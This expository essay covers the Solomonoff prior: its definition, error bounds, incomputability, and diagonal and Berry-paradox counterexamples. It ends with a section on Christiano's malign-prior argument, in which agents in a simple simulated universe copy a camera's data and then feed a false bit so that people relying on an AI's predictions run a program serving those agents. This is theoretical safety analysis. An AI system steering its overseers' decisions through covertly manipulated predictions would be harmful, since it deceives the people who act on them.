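# Adversarial and Self-Referential Counterexamples to the Solomonoff Prior

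## What the Solomonoff prior is and what has been proved about it

The Solomonoff prior is a probability distribution over sequences of data, such as a sensor's readings written in zeros and ones. It favours sequences that short computer programs can produce. Bayes's rule is a way to revise beliefs given new evidence, but it doesn't specify which hypotheses to consider or how strongly to believe each one beforehand. To fill this gap, Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to consider every hypothesis that can be expressed as a computer program and give the simpler ones more weight. Starting with these weights and updating them on the data is called Solomonoff induction.

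Some theorists treat this procedure as the ideal that any practical method of induction approximates, and strong theorems support their view. Critics have replied with specific hypotheses that seem to make the prior predict badly despite these theorems. The dispute often depends on details of the definitions, so the mathematics comes first.

### Random bits through a universal machine

The definition uses a monotone Turing machine. This machine has an input tape, which it reads one bit at a time without going back; an output tape, on which it writes bits that it can never erase; and a work tape for calculation. Its output can therefore only grow, and a finite program may keep writing forever.

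A universal machine can imitate every other machine. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) uses one whose input must begin with a description of some machine T, after which it treats all further bits exactly as T would. The end of the description must be recognizable from the description itself, because T's input starts right after it. There are infinitely many universal machines, and the one chosen for measuring all program lengths is called the reference machine, written U.

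The Solomonoff prior M(x) of a finite string x is the probability that the output of U begins with x when the bits on U's input tape are fair coin flips.

Nobody has put simplicity into this definition, yet it comes out. Suppose that U writes x after reading the ten bits of some program p. A fair coin spells out those ten bits with probability 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, and the output then begins with x whatever the later flips are. For a program of 20 bits the chance is about 1 in a million. Adding up all the ways in which x can arise gives the usual formula:

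M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and "minimal" means that U has read all of p, and nothing beyond it, when it writes the last bit of x. Without that restriction, the sum would also include every longer input that starts with p. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the terms 2^(−ℓ(p)) add up to at most 1.

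Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gets the same number by counting. He takes all 2^l inputs of length l, finds the fraction whose output begins with x, and lets l go to infinity. A minimal program p extends to 2^(l−ℓ(p)) inputs of length l, so it contributes 2^(−ℓ(p)) to the fraction.

Prediction is then a matter of conditioning. The probability that the next bit is 1, given the data x, is

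M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. Of all the weight on programs that have reproduced the data so far, this is the share on programs that go on to write a 1.

Some programs write x and then run forever without writing anything more, so the shares for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1. Mathematicians call a function with this defect a semimeasure. The standard fix is to rescale the two shares at every step so that they add up to 1. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a computable sequence of observations, containing no non-black raven, on which belief in "all ravens are black" falls infinitely often without rescaling but only finitely often with it. The bounds below still hold after rescaling, because it can only raise the probability of the bit that actually comes.

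### Two programs that disagree about the next bit

Suppose only two programs reproduce the data so far. Program A is 10 bits long and outputs a 0 next. Program B is 13 bits long and outputs a 1 next. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so A has 8 times the weight of B, and M gives a probability of 8/9 (about 89%) that the next bit is 0 and 1/9 that it is 1. If the next bit is 1, A is ruled out and B has all the weight from then on.

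In the real M, infinitely many programs fit any finite data, but the arithmetic is the same. The odds between A and B are still 8 to 1 after a million shared bits, because evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well does not change their relative odds. A hypothesis that matches the truth for a very long time and then diverges from it therefore keeps its initial odds against the truth until that point.

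M also adds up the weights of different programs that make the same prediction. If eight different 13-bit programs all continued with a 1, their combined weight would equal A's, and M would give even odds on the next bit. So the length of the shortest program for a prediction does not always determine how much weight the prediction gets.

### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

Most real data are noisy, and a hypothesis about noisy data is itself a probability distribution ν over sequences. To weight such hypotheses one needs a measure of their simplicity, and this is K, the complexity of an object: the length in bits of its shortest program on the reference machine. A string of a million ones has a low K, while a typical string of a million coin flips has a K of about a million, since nothing much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. For an infinite sequence, K is the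 length of the shortest program that goes on printing it. For a probabilistic hypothesis it is the length of the shortest program that picks out the distribution. (Specialists use several slightly different versions of K. The differences are small, and one symbol will do for all of them here.)

The second form of the prior, as Hutter presents it, is a weighted average of hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν in the class.

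The sum over deterministic programs and the sum over random sources agree up to a constant factor, because a deterministic machine that reads coin flips is itself a random source. The first flips can describe a machine T, and the later flips then serve as T's random input. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves a version without the constant factor, in which the weight of a hypothesis is the probability that the random input begins with some description of it.

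Those weights are not the same as 2^(−K(ν)). The same M can be written as a mixture in more than one way, with different weights on the hypotheses. In a small example from Lang, ν is the half-and-half average of two hypotheses ν₀ and ν₁. Giving a third of the weight to each of the three yields exactly the same predictions as giving half each to ν₀ and ν₁ and nothing to ν. Sterkenburg's *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that every universal mixture of this kind can be rewritten so that its weights dominate all other admissible weights. That property therefore does not single out the weights 2^(−K), which some writers had considered the best possible because of it. A claim that some hypothesis holds five per cent of the prior thus depends on how M is divided among hypotheses, whereas M's predictions are settled once the reference machine is fixed.

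### Dominance

Take any machine V, and let p be the description that makes U imitate V. With probability 2^(−ℓ(p)) the first coin flips spell out p, and from then on U behaves as V would on random input. So M gives every string x at least 2^(−ℓ(p)) times the probability that V gives it. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, uses this argument to show that a machine which can imitate all others has the property that the theory needs. Since every computable hypothesis μ is the output distribution of some machine, it follows that, up to a constant factor,

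M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x.

This property, called dominance, is strong because the fraction 2^(−K(μ)) depends on the hypothesis μ and not on the data. M therefore assigns every string, however long, at least that fixed fraction of the probability μ assigns it.

### The error bound

The main theorem about M follows from dominance in a few lines. We start with a deterministic source, a computable sequence x₁x₂x₃… that some program prints in full.

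The usual measure of a bad prediction is the log loss. If M gave the bit that came a probability q, the loss is −log₂ q: nothing if q was 1, one bit if q was 1/2, ten bits if q was about a thousandth. Over the first n steps the losses add up to minus the logarithm of the product of all these probabilities. But each of them is a ratio, M(x₁…xₜ) divided by M(x₁…xₜ₋₁), and in the product every numerator cancels the next denominator. What remains is M(x₁…xₙ). So

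total log loss after n steps = −log₂ M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ K.

The last step holds because the shortest program that prints the sequence contributes 2^(−K) to M(x₁…xₙ) at every n, and other programs can only add to the sum. The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound holds for the whole infinite sequence.

This can also be shown without logarithms. The programs start with a total weight of 1, and M always guesses the likelier bit. When a guess is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that wrote the wrong bit or wrote nothing, and all of that weight is removed. The true program is never removed, so the total never falls below 2^(−K). Since each wrong guess at least halves the total, M can guess wrong at most K times.

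Suppose the sequence has a complexity of 100 bits. The true program starts with a weight of only about 8 × 10^(−31), but M's total log loss is at most 100 bits however long the sequence runs, and the halving argument allows at most 100 wrong guesses. (Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), derives a looser limit of about 1.4 errors per bit of program, or 139 here, from a more general result.) A predictor that gave every bit a probability of one half would have a log loss of a million bits after a million steps.

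For a random source one cannot ask that M foresee each bit, only that its probabilities come close to the true ones. Let μ be the true distribution and h the data before step t. The theorem, in the form that Hutter gives it, is

Σ over all t of E{ Σ over a of ( M(a | h) − μ(a | h) )² } ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + c,

where a runs over the possible next symbols, E is the average over data drawn from μ, and c is a constant. In words: add up, over all time, the squared distance between M's probabilities and the true ones, and the expected total is finite and at most about 0.69 times the complexity of the source.

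The proof has the same structure as the previous one. By dominance, the expected logarithm of μ(x)/M(x), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is at most about K(μ) ln 2. This total is exactly the sum of the contributions from each step, and each contribution is at least the squared distance at that step.

If K(μ) = 100 and we ignore the constant, the sum is at most 69.3. M's probability for the next bit is then off by more than 0.1 on at most about 6,900 steps in expectation. Hutter also uses the bound to limit the losses from decisions based on M. If each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, and a predictor who knows μ would lose 10,000 in total, a predictor who relies on M would lose at most about 12,500. If the predictor who knows μ would lose a million, the excess is at most 2.4 per cent.

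Hutter argues that different weights could not do much better, because any other weighting that a short program can approximate yields a bound no better than this one up to a constant. A counting argument also shows that for most sources a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. All of these results bound total error and do not guarantee the accuracy of any particular prediction.

### Changing the reference machine

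Everything so far depends on U. The invariance theorem limits how much. Let V be a second universal machine, and let q be the shortest program for x on V. Put in front of q the description p that makes U imitate V, and the result is a program for x on U. So the complexity of x on U exceeds its complexity on V by at most ℓ(p), and the same argument runs in the other direction. In symbols,

|K(x on U) − K(x on V)| ≤ c for every x,

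where c depends on the two machines and not on x. The two priors likewise stay within constant factors of each other.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), specialists in algorithmic information theory take this as licence to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and they prove only theorems that hold for every choice. But the constant can be large. If the translation takes 200 bits, the two priors may differ on a given string by a factor of 2^200, roughly 10^60. Hutter accepts a length of 100, and perhaps even 2^30, as a constant of reasonable size, but rejects 2^500. He also grants that predictions from data shorter than a typical translation program can be arbitrary, which leaves room for dispute about whether some machines are more natural than others.

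The theorem covers K and the weights 2^(−K), but not the weights in Lang's exact version of the mixture. Lang describes a change of machine, which he credits to Cole Wyeth, that shrinks some of those weights by factors that have no upper bound.

### Why nobody can compute M

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs ever write x. Some programs run for a long time before writing it, others run forever without writing anything, and no general method can tell the two apart. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

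M(x) can still be approximated from below. The procedure runs all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time. Whenever some program p has written x, it adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to the estimate and excludes all longer inputs that begin with p. The estimate never decreases and converges to M(x), but no one can tell at any stage how far it is from M(x). A function that can be approximated this way is computable from below, or "lower semicomputable". K can be approximated from above by keeping track of the shortest program found so far, whose length can only decrease.

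Predictions are harder to approximate. M(1 | x) is the ratio of two such estimates, and because the numerator and denominator both rise, the ratio may go up and down many times before it settles. It does eventually settle, so M(1 | x) is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually stay near the right answer, though nothing indicates when they have started to do so.

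The distinction also determines which hypotheses belong in the mixture. Solomonoff's original class contained the computable distributions. No program can list exactly those, so the mixture over them is, in Hutter's words, "completely incomputable". In a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin, Leonid Levin solved this problem by admitting everything that is computable from below, including semimeasures. A program can list this larger class, so the mixture over it, M, is also computable from below and therefore belongs to its own class of hypotheses. However, a program that must finish its calculation before it writes the next bit cannot compute M's predictions, and this restriction affects hypotheses that try to consult M.

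### The assumption that the source is in the class

The error bound requires the true source to be computable, a condition statisticians call realizability. Any Bayesian method needs something like it, and Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that the hypotheses under consideration must be assumed to include the correct one. M differs from other Bayesian methods in the size of its hypothesis class. Hutter observes that the class includes all of today's valid theories of physics, and that finding a physical system outside it would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the view that a Turing machine can compute anything an effective procedure can. Schmidhuber, in *The New AI*, calls the computability assumption "apparently harmless".

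If the assumption fails, part of the guarantee still holds. Because M dominates every computable predictor, its total log loss exceeds that of any such predictor by at most the predictor's own complexity, wherever the data come from. For example, a coin's chance of heads might be a number that no program can compute. Laplace's simple rule estimates this chance from the tosses so far, and after a million tosses its total loss is only about ten bits more than that of someone who knows the chance. Hutter shows that M does as well as this rule up to a constant. However, M's total excess loss is no longer guaranteed to be finite, and may keep growing very slowly forever.

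The condition applies to the stream of data, and a program for the laws of physics alone does not predict any sensor reading. As Lang points out, a hypothesis about someone's observations has to compute the universe and also specify where and when in it the observations occur. Both parts add bits to the length of the program.

### Where the prior came from, and why some take it as an ideal

Solomonoff's two-part paper of 1964 proposed several ways of assigning probabilities to continuations of a string and tried them on three kinds of prediction problem. The theorem on squared errors followed in 1978. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter calls it the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity, a more careful claim than some later ones. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that the prior, although incomputable, could serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard'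 for induction systems".

The case for that status rests partly on the bounds and partly on how M handles old puzzles about evidence. Hutter's example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If a Bayesian starts with a uniform distribution over the proportion of black ravens in an unlimited population, this hypothesis has prior probability zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. M gives the all-black sequence a positive weight because a short program prints it, and the probability M assigns to the next raven being black tends to one as black ravens accumulate. M also penalises theories built around known facts, because a theory with the data written into it needs a program long enough to hold them and so starts with a correspondingly low weight.

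Leike and Hutter make the strongest claim, describing Solomonoff's theory as a formal solution to the problem of induction that needs only deductive argument to justify it. Young claims more modestly that the theory is the ideal model of predicting a single sequence with unlimited computing power, and adds that it has no natural account of learning from a collection of separate examples.

### Two families of counterexample

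If M is the ideal, it should make the predictions that a reasoner with unlimited computing power would want. The counterexamples are hypotheses for which that seems false.

Some of the counterexamples refer to the prior itself. The simplest is a source that computes which bit M gives the higher probability and then outputs the other one. M would predict every bit wrongly, so the error bound would seem to be false.

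Others involve agents. An honest hypothesis is a program that computes the universe the data come from and outputs the sensor's readings. Part of the program, the pointer, specifies where in that universe to read. An adversarial hypothesis computes some other universe, perhaps a much simpler one, whose inhabitants have worked out that someone elsewhere relies on M. They reproduce the data exactly for as long as it suits them, then output something different to steer whoever trusts the prediction. The prior is malign if such programs have enough weight to change important predictions. The two-program example shows why this is not obviously absurd. An adversarial program three bits shorter than the honest one would outweigh it 8 to 1, and those odds would stay the same however much past data both programs had matched.

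Showing that such a hypothesis does damage takes more than describing it. M's total loss on data from a computable source has a fixed upper bound, so a critic has to say what kind of failure can occur within that bound. The critic must also compare the lengths of the honest and adversarial programs, counting the pointer in both. This comparison needs a definite reference machine, because translating between machines could add a few hundred bits and reverse the result. The inhabitants of the other universe must also be able to find out what data to reproduce and what M would predict, even though M is not computable. If the adversarial hypothesis still comes out ahead, there is the further question of whether a reasoner who believed it would be making a mistake.

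## Hypotheses that refer to the prior itself

The error bound implies that no program can always output the bit to which M assigns lower probability. Every step of this counterexample has a proof, so we can examine exactly where an attempt to write such a program fails.

### Putnam's diagonal sequence

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. Putnam took the goal to be a universal learning machine and set two conditions for one. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, restates them for any prediction rule. The rule must detect every computable pattern, which means that if the data follow one, the probability it gives the correct next bit must eventually rise above one half and stay there. The rule must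 also be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it, but no rule meets both conditions.

The proof uses any computable predictor P to build a sequence that P predicts badly. The first bit is 0 if P assigns a probability above one half to 1, and is 1 otherwise. Each later bit follows the same rule, using P's probability given the bits before it. The sequence is computable because P is, yet P never assigns a probability above one half to the bit that comes next.

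Laplace's rule makes a simple example. After n bits containing k ones, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1.

| Data so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
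| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1.22 |

The sequence is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern. After six steps, Laplace's rule has lost 7.1 bits, more than the six bits lost by giving every bit a probability of one half. The rule counts ones and ignores their order, so it cannot learn the alternation. A predictor that checks for alternation would do well on this sequence, but the same construction produces a different sequence on which that predictor does badly.

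Carnap wanted to consider only laws of finite span, in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it, and he did not think that a rule of induction had to find every computable pattern. Putnam gave an example outside this class, the law that the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider it. The alternating sequence has a finite span, so Laplace's rule fails even by Carnap's standard. But if a computable rule learns every finite-span pattern, the sequence on which it fails must lie outside that class, and Carnap could then accept the proof and deny that the failure matters.

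Putnam also believed that scientists already have a method that meets both conditions. They keep a list of proposed hypotheses and predict with the first one that fits the data. Building on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, Sterkenburg replies that this method depends on whoever proposes the hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing something else, so a complete list would have to come from an uncomputable source. A Bayesian with access to the same list would do just as well.

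### The construction applied to M

Let d be the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which M gives the lower probability. To write the first bit, a program must determine whether M(0) or M(1) is smaller, but it can only approximate each from below. Suppose that after a thousand stages the estimates are 0.30 for M(0) and 0.28 for M(1). The first bit of d then appears to be 1. If a four-bit program later outputs a 1, it adds 1/16 to the estimate for M(1), raising it to about 0.34, and the first bit now appears to be 0. Either estimate may still rise, so no stage of the calculation establishes which probability is smaller, and a monotone machine cannot erase a bit it has already written.

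The sequence d is limit-computable, meaning that a program can find each bit if it may revise its guesses. Its guess for the first bit eventually stops changing, then its guess for the second does, and so on. An exact tie could keep a guess changing forever. Requiring a small margin before each change, with smaller margins at later positions, prevents this and affects the losses below by at most a constant.

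The error bound implies that d is not computable. If a 500-bit program printed d, M's total log loss on d would be at most 500 bits. But M gives each bit of d a probability of at most one half, so each bit adds at least one bit of loss, and the total exceeds 500 by step 501.

M fails on d at every step, but only mildly. In the discussion of Wei Dai's 2012 list of puzzles, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, one commenter remarked that M does the best it can on such a sequence, because its estimates converge to 50 per cent. This convergence follows from dominance. The fair-coin hypothesis gives every string of n bits a probability of 2^(−n), so M gives it at least 2^(−n−c) for some constant c, and M's total loss on the first n bits of d is at most n + c bits. M's loss on each bit of d is at least one bit, so the excesses over one bit add up to at most c for the whole infinite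 sequence. The excesses therefore tend to zero, and M's probability for the next bit tends to one half.

No computable predictor does much better on d either. M loses at least n bits in n steps, so by dominance a predictor with a complexity of 100 bits can beat coin tossing by at most 100 bits in total, even over a million steps.

A computable sequence can imitate d. At step t, its program runs the approximation of M for 2^t stages and outputs the bit with the lower estimated probability. The sequence therefore contradicts the prediction made after 2^t stages, but M itself mispredicts only a limited number of bits, since a short program prints the sequence. Any program for a universe whose inhabitants act on M's predictions is likewise restricted to approximations of M.

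M's predictions are limit-computable, but they are not computable and, unlike M(x), cannot even be approximated from below. Leike and Hutter proved this, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a shorter proof along the lines of Putnam's original argument. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some program produces estimates that rise toward M's predictions and never fall. We use this program to build a sequence, writing ones until its estimate of the probability that another 1 follows exceeds one half. This must happen eventually, because a short program prints ones forever and M comes to predict them. Since the estimates only rise, the true probability is above one half as well. We then write a 0, return to writing ones until the estimate passes one half again, write another 0, and so on. The result is a computable sequence on which M is wrong infinitely often, which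 the error bound rules out.

### Whether M is a universal learning machine

M meets Putnam's demand to detect every computable pattern but not his demand to be computable. Sterkenburg asks whether a weaker form of computability could be enough to make M a universal learning machine.

The most promising argument for this assumes nothing about where the data come from. Hans Reichenbach defended induction by saying that it succeeds if any method does, and M seems to have a similar guarantee. If the possible methods are exactly the hypotheses computable from below, M is one of them, and its total log loss on any data exceeds that of each of the others by at most a constant.

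A method of prediction has to deliver the conditional probabilities M(1 | x), which are only limit-computable. If every limit-computable predictor counts as a method, M has many more methods to compete with. For each of them, the diagonal construction gives a limit-computable sequence on which it never converges, but which some other limit-computable method predicts perfectly. No method in the class is then optimal, including M. If a method's predictions must instead be computable from below, M is not a method. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem recurs at each weaker level of computability, and concludes that Putnam was right.

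Anyone who tried to use M would run into this, because they would eventually have to stop approximating and make a prediction. If a computable rule determines when they stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. If no computable rule does, it is hard to see in what sense they could obtain the predictions.

This argument does not affect the error bound, and a theorist who treats M as a standard for judging predictors, without expecting anyone to run it, can accept all of it. Sterkenburg then asks why that theorist, who no longer requires computability, should not use a plain mixture of all the computable probability distributions instead. That mixture also converges on every computable source, and its probabilities add up to 1 without rescaling. With the weights 2^(−K), it satisfies the same kind of error bound, so the bound alone gives no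 reason to prefer M.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studies how much a predictor loses by being computable. Legg counts a predictor as learning a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, the rule "always guess 0" learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if it starts with a million random bits.

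The proof adds a few instructions to the predictor's program to reverse each guess. The new program prints a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, and the sequence's complexity is at most a constant above the predictor's. Since the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity must be above n minus the constant. A program that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must therefore be nearly 10,000 bits long. M learns all of these sequences and can be defined in a few lines, which is possible only because M is not a program.

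Legg also shows that predictors of about this minimum length exist. But he shows that for any consistent formal system, there is a limit on n beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor has this power. He puts the limit at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine. He further proves that one fixed, short and extremely slow predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the kth bit within 2^k steps for all large enough k. The sequences that require a long predictor therefore take too long to compute very far in practice.

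### Berry's paradox

Berry's paradox concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", which seems to define that number in fewer than twenty words. Dai turns it into an argument about priors. Take any probability distribution P over a list of objects, and let x be the first object whose probability is below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of three more than seven trillion levels high. This describes x in one sentence, so a prior that favours simple objects should not give x such a tiny probability. P does, so P is not the universal prior, whichever distribution we started with.

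This works for every computable P, and a proof needs only a little more care. Encode the objects as strings, none of which begins another, and choose a threshold 2^(−m). A program that contains a program for P can go through the objects in order, calculate each probability precisely enough, and print the first object it finds whose probability is certainly below the threshold. There must be one, because infinitely many probabilities that add up to at most 1 cannot all stay above it. The length of this program shows that

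K(x) ≤ K(P) + K(m) + c,

where c covers the search routine. M gives x at least 2^(−K(x)), and P gives it less than 2^(−m). Now let m grow. K(m) grows only about as fast as the logarithm of m, so the ratio between the two probabilities has no upper limit, and P cannot dominate every computable hypothesis as M does.

For example, suppose P has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the search routine takes 100 bits, and m is 10,000, which takes about 22 bits to write in an efficient code. M then gives x a probability of at least 2^(−1,122), while P gives it less than 2^(−10,000). One commenter thought the argument didn't settle the case where P is computable but very complex. That is correct if the threshold is fixed, but for any computable P, the threshold can be set low enough for the argument to work.

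The same construction does not work with M in place of P. The program would have to find the first object x with M(x) below 2^(−m), but its approximation of M starts at zero and only rises. Every object therefore appears to be below the threshold at first, and no stage of the calculation shows that an object will stay there. (A search for the first object found to be above the threshold would succeed.) The description still defines a specific x, and a program can make guesses that eventually settle on it, moving to a later object whenever the estimate for the current one gets too high. But since M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), every program that prints x must be more than m bits long. When m is 10,000, a one-line English description picks out an object that needs a program of more than 10,000 bits. This is not a contradiction, because the description is not a program that prints x.

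A commenter made this point to Dai, who agreed that Solomonoff induction does not count the sentence as a description of x. But Dai claimed that a correct formalisation of Occam's razor should count it, since x has a short description whether or not anyone can compute it. When another commenter asked why, Dai answered that some uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

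No prior can fully meet the demand that every object with a short description receive substantial probability. Whether a rational prior should try to meet it is a question about rational belief, which the mathematics does not settle. Suppose that a language can briefly define a prior P and a probability threshold. The same language can then briefly describe the first object to which P assigns a probability below the threshold. If P gave at least the threshold probability to everything with a short description in that language, it would have to do so for this object too, which contradicts the description. Dai infers that no formal prior captures what we mean by induction. One can also infer, as some commenters did, that we should not expect a prior to favour every object with a short description.

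### A device that reports the truth

Dai's other argument starts from Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth. Every sentence in the language of arithmetic can be given a code number. In the form used in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026), the theorem is that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. With such a formula, one could write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true.

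Suppose we replace M with a broader prior that gives weight to every description in some powerful logic, computable or not. Dai proposes weighting a description of l symbols by n^(−l), where n is the size of the alphabet. Now suppose an alien arrives with a device that it claims correctly determines whether any sentence of that logic is true. By Tarski's theorem, the logic contains no description of what the device does, so the prior gives the alien's claim a probability of zero. Dai says that we would give the claim a small positive probability, so the prior must be wrong.

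Mercier and colleagues prove a closely related result that doesn't involve aliens. It concerns priors over the sentences of arithmetic, together with statements about observations, that give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define such a prior, because "has probability 1" would then define truth. If the prior only has to respect what is provable, arithmetic can define suitable priors, but none of those Mercier and colleagues find is computable. They read this as a trade-off that Putnam had already identified between how much a language can express and how accessible the probabilities over it can be.

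One commenter replied to Dai that zero is the right probability because the device is impossible. If it answers every question about the universe and is itself part of the universe, we can ask it whether it will answer "no" to that same question, which it cannot answer correctly. Dai responded that his device judges only the sentences of one fixed logic, and that logic cannot describe the device. Describing a universe that contains the device requires a richer language, but such a universe is not contradictory. The theory of computation supports him. As Ord and Kieu explain in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A device that solves the halting problem for Turing machines is not itself a Turing machine, and it need not solve the halting problem for devices of its own kind.

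The commenter then tried to describe the device in second-order set theory, a strong theory that can also generalise over collections of sets. The proposed device prints "true" for a sentence that holds in every set, when each set is treated as the whole universe of discourse. Dai tested the proposal on the sentence "the axioms of set theory do not all hold". The axioms describe the totality of all sets, which he took to be too large to be a set. If no set satisfies the axioms, the sentence holds in every set, so the commenter's device prints "true". But the sentence is false in the totality itself, so Dai's device prints "false". The commenter objected that some sets may satisfy the axioms, and both admitted that the question was beyond their expertise. Still, the exchange shows how Dai argues in general. Whatever language his opponent uses to describe the device, he asks about a device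 that reports truth in that language.

### Predicting in an uncomputable universe

Several commenters replied that a prior can make good predictions without containing the hypothesis. M assigns a positive probability to every finite string, so it never rules out any answer the alien's device gives. The probability of the whole record shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer, but so does the probability of a record of ordinary coin flips.

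They also pointed out that M can use an uncomputable device. Suppose the aliens claim to have a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. We ask it about many programs and then run them. One computable strategy is to expect a program to run forever if that was the device's answer, and otherwise to allow some chance at each step that it will stop. Since M does almost as well as any computable strategy, it ends up using the device about as well as we would, without any hypothesis that specifies what the device is.

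M can even predict the oracle's answers. Suppose we ask the oracle about the first million programs in order, and h of them eventually stop. A program that contains the number h can run all million until h have stopped, and then print every answer correctly, because the rest will never stop. Legg uses the same trick to build his predictors. Writing down h and the number one million takes at most about 60 bits in his code, so M's total log loss on the million answers is at most about 60 bits plus a constant for the instructions. Predicting each answer with a coin toss would give a log loss of a million bits. The trick requires being able to observe that a program has stopped, so it does not carry over to a device that reports truth in arithmetic.

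If a physical device printed the sequence d, M would lose about one bit at every step forever. Someone whose prior covered programs with access to a halting oracle would soon predict the device perfectly, because a short program of that kind can print d by comparing M(0) with M(1). Dai accepted that Solomonoff induction could be inferior to some other method in an uncomputable universe, and a universe containing this device would be an exact example. The richer prior also has a diagonal sequence, which programs with a halting oracle cannot print, and predicting that sequence would require an even richer prior.

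How much this matters depends partly on physics, because no device prints d if the universe is computable. One commenter suggested that a working halting oracle would lead us to revise what we mean by "computable". Dai did not object to extending the prior in that way, but thought the extended prior would face the same problem with the next device.

He asked for either a method of induction that gives some positive probability to a truth-reporting device for every formal language, or a principled reason for giving such devices zero probability. A commenter replied that the first request runs into Tarski's theorem again. Whichever languages "every formal language" covers, none of them can define truth for all of them together, so a method stated in one of them leaves out at least one device. Nobody in the discussion gave a principled reason for assigning zero probability.

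## The argument that agents in simple universes could steer the predictions

The hypotheses in the adversarial counterexample are all ordinary programs that M already contains, so it needs no uncomputable device. The dispute is about how much weight these programs have. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, published the argument in 2016, and Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, filled in many of its steps. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, named the two universes Predictoria, where someone relies on M, and Adversaria, whose inhabitants try to influence M's predictions in Predictoria.

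### From a camera to a false prediction

Someone in Predictoria has recorded a camera's output as a long string of bits. They condition M on this string and will base an important decision on what M predicts next. In Christiano's version, the camera belongs to an AI system and the decision has large economic consequences.

The honest hypothesis for these data is fairly long, because its pointer has to pick out one device on one planet and specify how that device moves and turns light into bits. Fundamental physics does not single out any of these details. Christiano concluded that a quite different program might reproduce the same data with fewer bits.

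Very short programs can compute many universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules can produce very complicated behaviour. Suppose that in a universe about this simple, life appears and evolves into intelligent agents with preferences, who spread and control most of the universe late in its history. A program that computes this universe also needs an output rule, such as printing the state of one particular cell at regular intervals.

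The inhabitants eventually learn the laws of their universe and notice that these laws are simple. They conclude that programs which compute their universe and print something from it contribute to M, and that their own actions affect what these programs print. Xu illustrates this with a program that computes our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. We could choose this program's output by moving iron to and from the Moon, but this would change M only very slightly because the program is too long to have much weight. The inhabitants of Adversaria therefore look for the shortest output rules, perhaps ones that read cells close to those alive at the start, and take control of the places these rules read.

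Adversaria's inhabitants want to influence M because people in universes they can never reach act on its predictions. Xu suggests that Adversaria's inhabitants might want to change which program someone writes and runs next. A false prediction could lead Predictoria to run a program that serves them, or even one that recreates them in Predictoria.

The agents in Adversaria compute many possible universes, search them for people who use M to make important decisions, and choose which data to reproduce. Suppose they make one cell display exactly the bits from the camera in Predictoria. The program that computes Adversaria and prints this cell is then an adversarial hypothesis that fits every observation the honest hypothesis fits. Its share of the remaining weight grows as less accurate programs drop out, but its odds against the honest hypothesis never improve.

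When the decision comes, the inhabitants set the cell to the bit they want M to predict. If their program and others like it have enough weight, M gives the false bit a substantial probability. The camera's next reading may eliminate all these programs, but by then someone may have acted on the prediction.

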